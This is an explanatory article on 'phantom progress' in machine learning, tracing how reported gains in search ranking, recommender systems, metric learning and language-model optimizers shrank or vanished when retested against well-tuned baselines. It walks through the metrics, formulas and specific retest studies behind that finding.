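# Phantom progress in machine learning: reported gains that disappear against tuned baselines

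## How gains in search research failed to add up, 1998–2019

Machine learning researchers usually claim progress by running a new method and an existing one, the baseline, on the same data and reporting that the new method scores higher. Phantom progress is reported improvement that disappears when the baseline is well chosen and well tuned. The phrase comes from a study of recommender systems, but search engine researchers had already found the same pattern in their own literature.

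### Unequal tuning and luck

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far a model's parameters move at each step). Tuning means trying several hyperparameter values and keeping those that score best. Researchers compare the values on a validation set and hold back a separate test set for the final score, because a score on data that guided the choice tends to be too high. The random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights. Changing the seed usually changes the score slightly, even when the settings stay the same.

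Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of each are normally distributed around 70 with a standard deviation of 2. A team invents one of them, tries it 20 times and keeps the best score. It runs the other, the baseline, once, with settings taken from somebody else's code. The best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the team should expect about 73.7 for its own method and 70 for the baseline, a gap of 3.7 points. With five tries the expected gap would be 2.3 points, and with a hundred about 5. If both methods get 20 tries, the expected gap is zero.

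If the 20 scores differ because the settings differ, anyone who copies the winning settings will get about 73.7 again, and only the comparison is unfair. If the team changed only the seed, the scores differ by chance and the winning score is inflated, so a rerun with a new seed should come out near 70. Giving the baseline as many tries would still close the gap, but both scores would be too high, and it takes repeated runs to show that. In search research, the problem was mostly unfair comparison with baselines that would have scored higher if somebody had tuned them.

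Significance tests give little protection against phantom gains. The usual test in search research checks whether the difference between two finished systems is larger than variation between queries would produce. It does not account for how many versions of each system the researchers tried, or whether a much better system already existed.

### A decade of results on fixed collections

In ad hoc retrieval, the research term for ordinary search, a system receives a new query and ranks a fixed set of documents by relevance. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation, supplies the standard test collections. Each contains documents, topics representing what users want to know, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Teams submit ranked lists, called runs, and the organisers score them. Anyone can later score a new system against the same judgments,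 so a result from 2008 can be compared with one from 1998.

The usual score is mean average precision (MAP). For each relevant document in a query's ranking, one calculates the fraction of documents up to and including it that are relevant. Average precision (AP) is the sum of those fractions divided by the number of relevant documents in the collection. If there are three relevant documents and a system ranks them 1st, 3rd and 10th, the fractions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, and AP is about 0.66. MAP is the mean of AP over all queries.

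In *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues used these collections to check a decade of published claims. The counts given here come from *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper published the same year by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues. The researchers went through the proceedings of two leading conferences, SIGIR for 1998–2008 and CIKM for 2004–2008, and found 108 papers that reported scores for ad hoc retrieval on TREC data. Four of these papers shared authors with the survey. For each paper, the researchers recorded the scores of the baseline and the improved system, then plotted the pairs by year.

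The plots showed no upward trend. Many results from 2008 fell below the median run of the original TREC evaluation ten years earlier. Armstrong and colleagues found that the baselines were weaker still, often scoring below the median original system. Only three papers reported any ad hoc result above the best automatic run (one without human intervention) from the original evaluation. The best score in a large pool of runs is partly due to luck, which is the best-of-20 effect again. Armstrong and colleagues considered this but were still surprised, because only the original teams had worked without hindsight.

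Terrier, a free public search engine released in 2005, reached a MAP of 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection using a standard keyword formula and automatic query expansion. That beat all but four of the results published on the collection since Terrier's release. Few papers used such a system as their baseline, and few used the same data. The 108 papers used 83 different test collections, made by subsetting and recombining 11 base collections, so readers often could not compare one paper's results with another's.

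The survey did find progress on one task, a TREC 2003 web task called topic distillation, where published scores kept rising. This makes it less likely that the flat ad hoc plots were caused by the survey's counting method.

Dozens of significant improvements can leave the best available result unchanged if each is measured against a weak baseline. Suppose three teams each start from a system with a MAP of 0.20 and each report a technique that raises it to 0.22. All three gains may be significant and real, but if a system at 0.25 has existed for years, none of them improves on the best result. Combining the three techniques in one system might yield 0.26, but that depends on additivity, the property that a technique which improves a weak system also improves a strong one. Gains can fail to add when techniques fix the same fault. For example, two methods of finding documents that use different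 words from the query will overlap, so the second helps less once the first is in place.

Armstrong and colleagues argued that even a significant gain over a poor baseline should not by itself earn publication. Their remedy was evaluatIR.org, a shared online database where authors could compare their own runs with many existing ones and reviewers could check whether a claimed improvement held against results other than the chosen baseline. They recognised that authors who used the database would risk summary rejection, because few new methods looked competitive with established systems. Nine years later, Lin reported in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that the database had never gained traction and that several similar efforts had floundered.

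### Do gains carry over to strong systems?

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) argued in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the 2009 plots, often cited as proof that ad hoc search had stopped improving, did not support so strong a conclusion. A TREC topic has a short title, a longer description and an even longer narrative, and a team may build its query from the title alone or from all three. The plots put results from both kinds of query on the same axes, under a line for the best TREC run, which had commonly used all three parts. Many later papers used only titles, so their results were often compared with those of systems that had much more information about the topic.

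Kharazmi and colleagues redrew one set of plots to compare title-only results with the best title-only run. On every collection shown, more than one published result beat that older run, and on two collections most did. So search had improved somewhat, at least for short queries. The criticism of weak baselines still held after this correction, because many of the title-only papers had used them too.

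Kharazmi and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about additivity than the original survey. Armstrong and colleagues had tested classic techniques such as stemming (reducing words to their roots) and query expansion inside one search engine, and found that the gains were additive on average, though not always. Kharazmi and colleagues tested a newer family of techniques, search result diversification, which reorders a list so that the top documents cover several meanings of an ambiguous query. They applied nine variants to 71 runs that teams had submitted to TREC's web track in 2009–2011, and sorted the runs into weak, medium and strong by their score before diversification.

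One method, xQuAD, significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak runs but only one of the ten strong ones. Other variants made results worse. A related method that took its list of possible meanings from a web directory, instead of from TREC's own topic descriptions, made eight of the ten strong runs significantly worse. The strong runs still had room to improve. When Kharazmi and colleagues reordered the same documents using the correct answers, scores were on average 24% higher than those of the diversified runs. In a re-analysis of another team's microblog search results, with thirty baselines, weak systems likewise nearly always gained, while strong ones did not gain significantly.

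They also found that testing a technique on many weak baselines could not stand in for testing it on one strong baseline. Even significant improvements on three-quarters or more of the weak baselines gave only some assurance that the technique would not harm a strong one. Researchers in the field rarely tested on strong baselines. In seven diversification papers from SIGIR 2010–2012, 44.4% of the baselines fell in the weak band, the rest in the medium band and none in the strong band.

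Akcay, Altingovde and colleagues (2017), in *On the Additivity and Weak Baselines for Search Result Diversification Research*, first repeated the experiment and got broadly the same answer. Then they looked at how Kharazmi and colleagues had tuned xQuAD. The method scores each document by a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × relevance to the query + λ × coverage of meanings not yet covered,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Kharazmi and colleagues had used one value, 0.9, for all 71 runs. Akcay and colleagues chose λ separately for each run, using some of the queries to pick the value and the others to score it. The best values turned out to be scattered across the whole range. With this change xQuAD significantly improved seven of the ten strong runs.

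| Runs significantly improved by xQuAD | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazmi and colleagues, λ = 0.9 for all runs | 18 of 19 | 25 of 42 | 1 of 10 |
| Akcay and colleagues, λ = 0.9 for all runs | 17 of 19 | 33 of 42 | 3 of 10 |
| Akcay and colleagues, λ tuned for each run | 19 of 19 | 36 of 42 | 7 of 10 |

Tuning was only part of the explanation. Kharazmi and colleagues had measured relevance to the query with BM25 scores instead of each run's own scores. BM25 is a standard keyword formula that weighs how often a query word occurs in a document, how rare the word is and how long the document is. Replacing a strong run's scores with BM25's discards much of what made the run strong. When Akcay and colleagues also used BM25 scores, tuning λ for each run improved only three of the ten strong runs, compared with seven when they used the original scores.

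Here the under-tuned method was the new one rather than the baseline, so its gains on strong systems looked smaller than they were. This does not show that gains add up in general, because there were only ten strong runs, and on a second measure of diversity the tuned method improved three of eight. But a technique's failure to improve a strong system is weak evidence against it unless someone has tuned the technique for that system. Akcay and colleagues still recommended strong baselines when available, but considered a medium one workable otherwise.

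### Neural ranking and the Robust04 collection

By the late 2010s neural networks had transformed computer vision and language processing, and many search researchers were reporting gains from them. In December 2018, in the newsletter *SIGIR Forum*, Lin doubted that these gains were real for researchers without a search company's vast click logs. He compared the results of two recent neural papers, which he did not name, with a keyword baseline he had carefully tuned. The comparison used Robust04, a test collection of news articles and about 250 topics from the TREC 2004 Robust Track.

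The baseline combined BM25 with RM3, a query expansion method. RM3 runs the query once, picks out characteristic words from the top documents, adds them to the query and searches again. Lin searched exhaustively over 760 combinations of settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3. In one of the two papers, the best neural model had an AP of 0.2971, against 0.2865 for the paper's own query expansion baseline. Lin's tuned baseline scored 0.2973, which removed the whole gain. The other paper reported 0.272 for its best model and compared it only with versions of BM25, which scored 0.238 and 0.250. Lin's tuned baseline scored between 0.295 and 0.300 in that comparison. Lin acknowledged that this second paper's main experiments were on a different collection. Also, two papers picked to illustrate a complaint cannot show how common the problem is.

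He mostly blamed a lack of effort on baselines rather than dishonesty. The more time researchers spend improving a baseline, the smaller the gain they can report, and a group that holds itself to a higher standard than its competitors will publish less. He also pointed out that programs called BM25 differ in dozens of small choices, such as how they split text into words, so they score differently.

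In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype,"* Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2019) surveyed papers that reported results on Robust04, rather than relying on the two examples. They extracted usable AP scores from 109 papers, 18 neural and 91 non-neural. They compared these scores with the median TREC run for title queries, which scored 0.258, and with an RM3 run that used default settings.

- In 36 papers (33%) the baseline was below the TREC median.
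- In 65 papers (60%) the best result was below untuned RM3. Among the neural papers it was 12 of 18.
- Six papers (5.5%) beat the best run from 2004, at 0.333.
- The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper that combined the rankings of several systems. Nothing in the following decade had come close.

Some of the 109 papers were about speed or theory and weren't attempts to raise the score, so the 60% overstates how many attempts failed. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues used each paper's best score under any realistic condition, which favors the papers.

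Yang and colleagues then tested directly whether gains from neural models add to those from a strong baseline. They used each of five models from MatchZoo, a public toolkit, to reorder the output of a well-tuned BM25 and RM3 system, blending the two sets of scores. The tuned system alone had an AP of 0.3033, better than the results in 86 of the 109 papers. A model called DRMM raised it to 0.3152, a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The other four models scored between 0.2995 and 0.3051, with no significant change. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the result covers only MatchZoo's versions of the models, trained on the relevance judgments of a single collection. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) describes a later replication that reached the same conclusion with more models and entirely different code.

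By then Lin had changed his mind about neural search. *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), which he wrote for the newsletter's December 2019 issue and subtitled "a recantation", took back his "heretical beliefs" of a year before. His change of mind followed BERT, a neural network that Google released in October 2018. BERT is a transformer, a type of network that relates every word in a passage to every other. Google had pretrained it on large amounts of ordinary text, so it had learned a good deal about language before being trained on any search queries. This met Lin's objection about data, since a pretrained model needs far fewer relevance judgments to rank well.

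BERT's first test came in January 2019 on MS MARCO, a collection of real queries from Microsoft's Bing. Systems are scored there by the reciprocal of the rank of the first relevant passage in the top ten, averaged over queries. According to Lin and colleagues, the best system before BERT scored 0.281, and within a week BERT raised the best score to 0.359. Google had published the model, which helped at least two other teams confirm its effectiveness within weeks. At TREC 2019, BERT-based systems from many teams did substantially better as a group than earlier neural systems. The earlier neural gains had mostly lacked such agreement between independent teams.

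BERT also ended the long standstill on Robust04. *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval* (Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which Lin also co-authored, presented a system named Birch. It trains BERT on MS MARCO passages and then on tweets, uses it to score each sentence of a news article, and adds the best sentence scores to the article's keyword score. BERT itself was not trained on Robust04 judgments. In the figures that Lin and colleagues reproduce, Birch reached a MAP of 0.3697, just above the 2009 record of 0.3686.

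Birch's lead over the old record is fragile. Birch came in three versions, using one, two or three sentences per article, and the one-sentence version scored 0.3676, below the old record. Birch's gain over keyword search is much more robust. The baseline reported with Birch scored 0.2903, lower than the 0.3033 that Yang and colleagues had got from careful tuning. Birch still beats the tuned score by 0.066, about sixty times its margin over the old record.

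## Recommenders and image-retrieval methods retested, 2019–2021

While search researchers were arguing over Robust04, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) ran a similar check on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, books or products. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, they reran recently published neural recommenders against older, simpler methods. They called what they found "phantom progress" and blamed it mainly on the choice of baselines and the failure to tune them.

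### Neural recommenders against simple methods

Top-n recommendation is the task of choosing the n items that a user is most likely to want. The data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a mark wherever a user has bought, watched or rated an item. Researchers hide some of the marks, give the recommender the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear in its lists. Recall is the share of a user's hidden items that the list contains. Hit rate is the share of users whose single hidden item is in the list, and NDCG is higher the nearer the hidden items are to the top. In a name such as Recall@20, the number is the length of the list.

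Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found 18 papers proposing deep learning methods for recommendation in four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018. They counted a paper as reproducible if they could get working code from its authors and at least one of the original datasets. After they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days, seven papers qualified. They then compared the methods in these seven with several simple baselines, using the original data and scoring.

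The most familiar of the baselines is item-based nearest neighbours (ItemKNN), which recommends items similar to those the user already has. Two items count as similar if the same people chose both:

s_ij = (r_i · r_j) / (‖r_i‖ ‖r_j‖ + h)

Here r_i is the column for item i, with a 1 for each user who chose it and a 0 for everyone else. The numerator is the number of users who chose both items, and ‖r_i‖ is the square root of the number who chose item i. Without h, the formula is the ordinary cosine similarity. The shrink term h mainly lowers similarities based on few users. Suppose two obscure films have the same two viewers and no others, while two popular films have 400 viewers each, 200 of them in common. The cosine similarity is 1 for the obscure pair and 0.5 for the popular pair. With h set to 10, the obscure pair falls to 0.17 and the popular pair only to 0.49. To score a new item for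 a user, the method adds up its similarities to the items the user has already chosen, counting only the k nearest neighbours.

Even this method has settings that affect its results. For each baseline, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used an automatic search to try 35 combinations of settings, with k between 5 and 800 and h between 0 and 1,000. After this tuning, six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than at least one simple baseline.

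### Where the false gains came from

When the collaborative memory network (CMN) was introduced in 2018, its inventors reported that it beat every baseline on every measure. The baselines included ItemKNN without the shrink term, and the inventors did not explain how they had tuned any of them. On CiteULike-a, a dataset of scientific papers that users had saved, tuned ItemKNN beat CMN on three of four measures. RP3β, a graph method from 2017, beat CMN on all four, with an HR@5 of 0.823 against 0.807 and an NDCG@5 of 0.711 against 0.667. RP3β takes a random walk from a user to an item, then to another user who chose that item, then to another of that user's items, and it lowers the scores of popular items. On a third dataset, Epinions, CMN beat all the personalised baselines. But recommending the most popular items to everyone, which the inventors had not tried, scored 0.543 against CMN's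 0.420.

A weak method can also become the baseline for the next round of papers. This happened with neural collaborative filtering, a 2017 method whose best version is NeuMF. On MovieLens 1M, a set of a million film ratings, NeuMF had an HR@10 of 0.712, well above the nearest-neighbour methods. SLIM, a linear model from 2011 that learns similarities between items by regression, scored 0.716 and was ahead on the other three measures too. A gap that small is weak evidence that SLIM is better. But many later researchers used NeuMF as their state-of-the-art baseline, and they could beat it without showing any improvement over the 2011 model.

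On CiteULike-a, a 2017 method called CVAE reached a Recall@50 of 0.077, improving on the 0.054 of its 2015 neural predecessor, CDL. But a version of ItemKNN that also used the content of the papers scored above 0.18.

The problem with SpectralCF, a 2018 method, was in the data. On the training and test split of MovieLens 1M that its inventors published, SpectralCF's Recall@20 was 50% higher than the best baseline's. On two other datasets it did worse than every baseline, including a list of the most popular items, so Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined the published split. In a random split, items that are popular in the training set should be about equally popular in the test set, but many here were not. The test set's Gini index, which runs from 0 when all items are equally popular towards 1 when a few account for nearly all interactions, was 0.92, compared with about 0.79 for a truly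 random split. The researchers asked the inventors about this but got no explanation.

They then made their own random splits and tuned SpectralCF for them. Its Recall@20 was 0.184, against 0.185 for recommending the most popular items and 0.291 for RP3β. SpectralCF trailed the most-popular list on five of six measures and led by 0.001 on the sixth.

The exception among the seven was Mult-VAE, a 2018 method that compresses each user's history into a short code and reconstructs the history from it. It beat the best simple baseline by 10–20%. On the Netflix data, its lead over a tuned SLIM was smaller, with a Recall@20 of 0.263 against 0.255, and SLIM had a slightly higher NDCG@20.

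*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021) is a larger version of the group's study. It covered 26 papers from six conferences. Twelve of the papers were reproducible, and the group tried 50 settings for each baseline. Nearest-neighbour and other simple methods beat eight of the 12. Adding linear models and matrix factorization raised the count to 11. (Matrix factorization gives every user and item a short list of numbers and predicts a match from the product of the two lists.) Mult-VAE was again the exception, but it clearly beat all the older methods on only one of two datasets.

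In seven of the 12 cases, the code or the paper showed that the method's developers had used test data to choose how long to train or which result to report. This inflates the new method's score even if the baselines are sound.

The figure of 11 out of 12 comes from comparing each neural method with the best of about a dozen baselines. No single simple method won everywhere, so the figure does not show that a researcher could have picked one old method in 2015 and ignored everything since.

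### Unequal tuning in the other direction

In both studies, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the baselines afresh but ran every neural method except SpectralCF with the settings its inventors had reported. An obvious objection is that they had criticised other researchers for tuning only one side. They argued that the inventors had already found the best settings for the same datasets and scoring.

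In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) gave a fuller and different defence of retesting models with their reported settings. They argued that such a retest examines the evidence in the original paper, not the method's full potential. In their view, whoever proposes a new method must show that it beats strong baselines, and having to retune every computationally demanding neural model would make checking impractical. They also accepted that the reported settings were probably not the best available, because researchers who compared their methods with weak baselines had little reason to keep tuning.

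That concession undermines the justification given in 2019, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that the original papers did not demonstrate progress. The retests support that claim but leave open whether the neural methods would win after equal tuning. Search research on xQuAD had already shown how much a new method can gain from proper tuning.

Other comparisons avoid this asymmetry. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), by Rendle and colleagues, examined rating prediction on a larger MovieLens dataset of 10 million ratings. Plain matrix factorization, carefully set up, beat the published result of every new method from the previous five years, so each new method was represented by its inventors' own best figure. The earlier researchers had searched for hyperparameters, reported statistical significance and made their work reproducible, but their baselines were still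 poor. Weak baselines are not always a sign of carelessness, because it is difficult to run somebody else's method well.

*Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) compared old and new algorithms in a common framework and found that the latest models were often not the best. The datasets were fairly small, which may favour simple methods. A later comparison by the same group, summarised by Benigni and colleagues, was more favourable to neural networks, with at least some graph neural networks beating the traditional methods on some datasets.

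### The same problems in 2025 and 2026

To see whether researchers had changed their habits, Benigni and colleagues tested four recommenders from the 2023 and 2024 SIGIR conferences that used diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. A diffusion recommender adds noise to a user's history, or to a numerical summary of it, and learns to remove the noise. They ran each model ten times and tuned 18 baselines with up to 50 settings each. For each of the four papers, at least one existing method matched or beat the new one.

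The reported result for DiffRec, the first of the four, was reproducible but did not beat a tuned baseline. On a dataset of Amazon book ratings, its inventors had reported an NDCG@10 of 0.0451, and the ten reruns averaged 0.0450. The best DiffRec variant reached 0.0566, while tuned ItemKNN scored 0.0743.

The effectiveness of another model, GiffCF, varied by as much as 18% between runs. All four original papers reported single figures with no measure of spread. In the published version of their study, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) counted nine algorithms and could fully reproduce only 25% of the reported results.

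Sharing code has become much more common but has not solved the problem. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro, 2025) examined ten papers on graph-based recommenders. According to Benigni and colleagues, 90% of the papers in that study came with code for at least the new model, compared with the 39% that were reproducible in 2019. Baselines have improved less. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) looked for phantom progress in systems that try to infer a user's intentions. Shehzad and colleagues point out that most of the baselines in the papers they examined were themselves recent neural models and only a few were traditional.

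*Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) surveyed 51 papers from a conference track for reproducibility studies and concluded that they had improved transparency but mostly consolidated existing practice instead of challenging it. As one practical response, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4DiRec*, built a shared test bench for 14 diffusion recommenders, with common rules for preparing data and for settings such as the number of noise-removal steps. They do not assume that diffusion models beat other methods.

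### Metric learning for image retrieval

Researchers in image retrieval put all the methods through the same training procedure, whereas the recommender studies kept each new method's own experimental set-up. The image-retrieval methods use metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a search returns the photographs whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Much of the research consists of proposing new loss functions, the quantities that training is meant to reduce.

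The contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images:

L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between two images of different classes, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss reaches zero once the matching pair is closer than m_pos and the other pair is further apart than m_neg. The triplet loss compares two distances from one image, the anchor:

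L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The triplet loss is zero when the anchor is closer to an image of its own class (at distance d_ap) than to an image of another class (at distance d_an) by at least the margin m. It therefore does not impose the same distance thresholds on every class.

By 2020 many papers claimed to have improved on the contrastive loss by more than 100% and on the triplet loss by nearly 50%. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that papers had reported very low scores for these classic losses, and that some of the scores seemed to come from a single 2016 paper. That paper's implementation used only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from each batch of N images, so it would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value tends to be about 0.1. Most later researchers copied the low scores instead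 of running the old losses themselves.

Some of the gains came from better networks. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while the competing methods had used the older GoogleNet. Musgrave and colleagues tested both networks on CUB200, a standard set of bird photographs, before any metric learning. The nearest image was of the right species 48.7% of the time with ResNet50 and 41.1% with GoogleNet, so the new method started with a lead of more than seven points. In another case, the code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which the paper did not mention. Its authors said this added two points on CUB200.

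Most of the papers also had no validation set. Their authors checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest one.

To compare the losses fairly, Musgrave and colleagues trained 13 of them, plus one variant, on the same network with the same image processing, batch size and optimizer (the rule that updates the network's parameters). They tuned each loss's settings with 50 steps of automatic search. Each step used four-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the training classes into four parts and validated on each part in turn after training on the other three. They then trained the network ten times with each loss's best settings and averaged the test scores.

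Their main score was MAP@R, which is like the MAP used in search research but counts only the R nearest results, where R is the number of other images in the query's class. The table gives MAP@R in per cent, computed from the joined embeddings of the four cross-validation models. Cars196 contains photographs of cars, and SOP contains photographs of products sold online.

| | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
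|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | 14.21 | 5.91 | 23.44 |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 23.69 | 23.02 | 43.37 |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 26.53 | 24.89 | 44.39 |
| Best loss tested | 26.70 (CosFace, 2018) | 28.07 (Multi-Similarity, 2019) | 47.41 (ArcFace, 2019) |

The reported gains of over 100% disappeared in the retest, but smaller gains remained on two of the three datasets. The best loss beat the contrastive loss by 13% on Cars196 and 7% on SOP, both well outside the 95% confidence intervals. Picking the best of 14 losses on each dataset does not fully explain these gains, because CosFace alone beat the contrastive loss by 11% on Cars196 and 6% on SOP. On CUB200, the best loss led by less than the margin of error. Matthew Hutson's May 2020 news article in *Science* summarised the result as showing that accuracy had not improved since 2006, which is right for CUB200 but too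 strong for the other two datasets. Musgrave and colleagues more carefully described the newest losses as marginally better than the classic ones, and sometimes level with them.

CosFace and ArcFace came from face recognition, and metric learning researchers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons. FastAP, from 2019, scored below the older contrastive loss on all three datasets.

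FastAP's results also show the weakness of using one training procedure for every loss. When Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256 on CUB200, most results hardly changed, but FastAP improved a good deal and caught up with the rest. The search had covered the settings of each loss, but not the batch size or the embedding size, so a loss that needed different values would look worse than it was. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had criticised the same practice in one recommender paper, which used a single embedding size for all the baselines. Fixing such settings isolates the effect of the loss function, while tuning them for each method shows what each can achieve, and the two comparisons may well give different results.

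### Pruning, image generation and language models

Researchers in other parts of machine learning reported similar findings between 2018 and 2020. Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which shrinks a neural network by removing some of its connections, and found the comparisons so inconsistent that they could not tell how much progress the field had made. Lucic and colleagues tested generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original 2014 design. In language modelling, Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time, and it outperformed newer architectures. Hutson's article in *Science* described these cases alongside the retests of search engines, recommenders and image retrieval,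 and showed a wider audience that weak comparisons were a problem across much of AI research.

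## Speedups and reasoning gains in language models rechecked, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers rechecked claims that new optimizers could train large language models on half as much text as the standard optimizer needs, and that reinforcement learning had made small models much better at mathematics. Weak baselines explained much of the reported gain in both cases, but some of the gains were real, and at least one recheck may have made the new methods look worse than they are.

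### What an optimizer speedup measures

A language model learns mostly in pretraining, where it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. The usual optimizer is AdamW, which updates the model's parameters after each batch of text. Apart from a correction that matters only early in training, Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, gives its update for a parameter w as:

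m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε) − ηλw

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as w increases, and m and v are running averages of g and g². The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v evens out the steps, so a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001 and one with a steady gradient of 1 both move by about η, the learning rate. If a gradient keeps changing sign, its values cancel in m and the parameter hardly moves. The last term, weight decay, shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero, and λ sets how strongly.

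AdamW treats every parameter separately, while the newer optimizers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo work on whole matrices of parameters. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient matrix. This average can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each independent direction. Muon uses approximately UVᵀ as the update, which gives all the directions equal strength so that a few strong ones don't dominate.

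An optimizer's speedup is the number of training tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the new optimizer needs. Suppose an AdamW recipe copied from an older paper needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.0, and a new optimizer needs 5 billion. The reported speedup is 2. If a better learning rate lets AdamW reach the same loss with 6.5 billion tokens, the speedup falls to 1.3. If tuned AdamW needs only 5 billion, the speedup is 1, which means the new optimizer is no faster.

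### Eleven optimizers with separate tuning

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that new optimizers had repeatedly been compared with poorly tuned baselines. Most inventors of recent optimizers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, but several had copied their AdamW settings from the 2020 GPT-3 paper. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast.

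Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that a 2022 study found to be the best use of a fixed computing budget. For each optimizer, they started from hyperparameters close to its inventors' own and changed one at a time. They kept a new value if it cut the validation loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when a full pass through the hyperparameters produced no such cut. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, then retuned only the sensitive hyperparameters for six more. For the largest model, they extrapolated the hyperparameters from a fitted curve.

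To calculate speedups, they fitted AdamW's loss at each model size as

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

where D is the number of training tokens and α, B and β are constants. If Muon reached some loss after D tokens, they solved this equation for the number AdamW would have needed.

No optimizer had a speedup above 1.4. The matrix-based ones did best, with speedups of about 1.3 for models up to 520 million parameters but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, after 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten standard tests and Muon 66.98%, so Muon's slightly lower loss had no visible benefit. SOAP's inventors, among the few to tune AdamW independently, had claimed a speedup of 1.4, the closest claim to what Wen and colleagues measured.

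A comparison can be unfair even when every optimizer has the same settings. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Tuning the baseline may not help if the experiment has another flaw. The inventors of Sophia, another optimizer, had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate much lower than usual. With proper shuffling, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

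Comparing optimizers partway through training is also misleading. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards zero over a run, which reduces the loss by different amounts for different optimizers. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is not what the optimizer would have achieved in a run planned to end there. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times before the end of training.

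### The dispute over larger models

A speedup that shrinks from 1.4x to 1.1x as models grow might vanish in the larger models that companies train. Wen and colleagues predicted from their fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In December 2025, Qiu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that poorly chosen settings probably caused such declines.

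A full search for the best settings takes too much compute on a very large model, so researchers tune a small model and scale its settings up. The right scaling rule depends on the optimizer. Each entry of an AdamW update has roughly the same size however wide the model is (the width is the number of values a layer passes on), so in a wider model more entries add up and the learning rate has to fall in proportion to 1/width. Muon already limits the combined effect of its update, so for a square matrix its learning rate should stay the same. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon in a model eight times as wide would give Muon an eighth of the learning rate it needs.

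Qiu and colleagues scaled learning rates by the rule for each optimizer and weight decay as 1/width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then kept speedups of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the speedups quickly disappeared without this scaling. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly with computation. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 0.02/0.05, or 40%, in computation.

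This is a plausible criticism of the 1.1 figure. Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW, so an error in Muon's settings could have gone unnoticed. Such an error is probably not the whole explanation, because the speedups had already begun to shrink between the smaller sizes, where they had tuned every optimizer directly. The two groups also used different data and training lengths.

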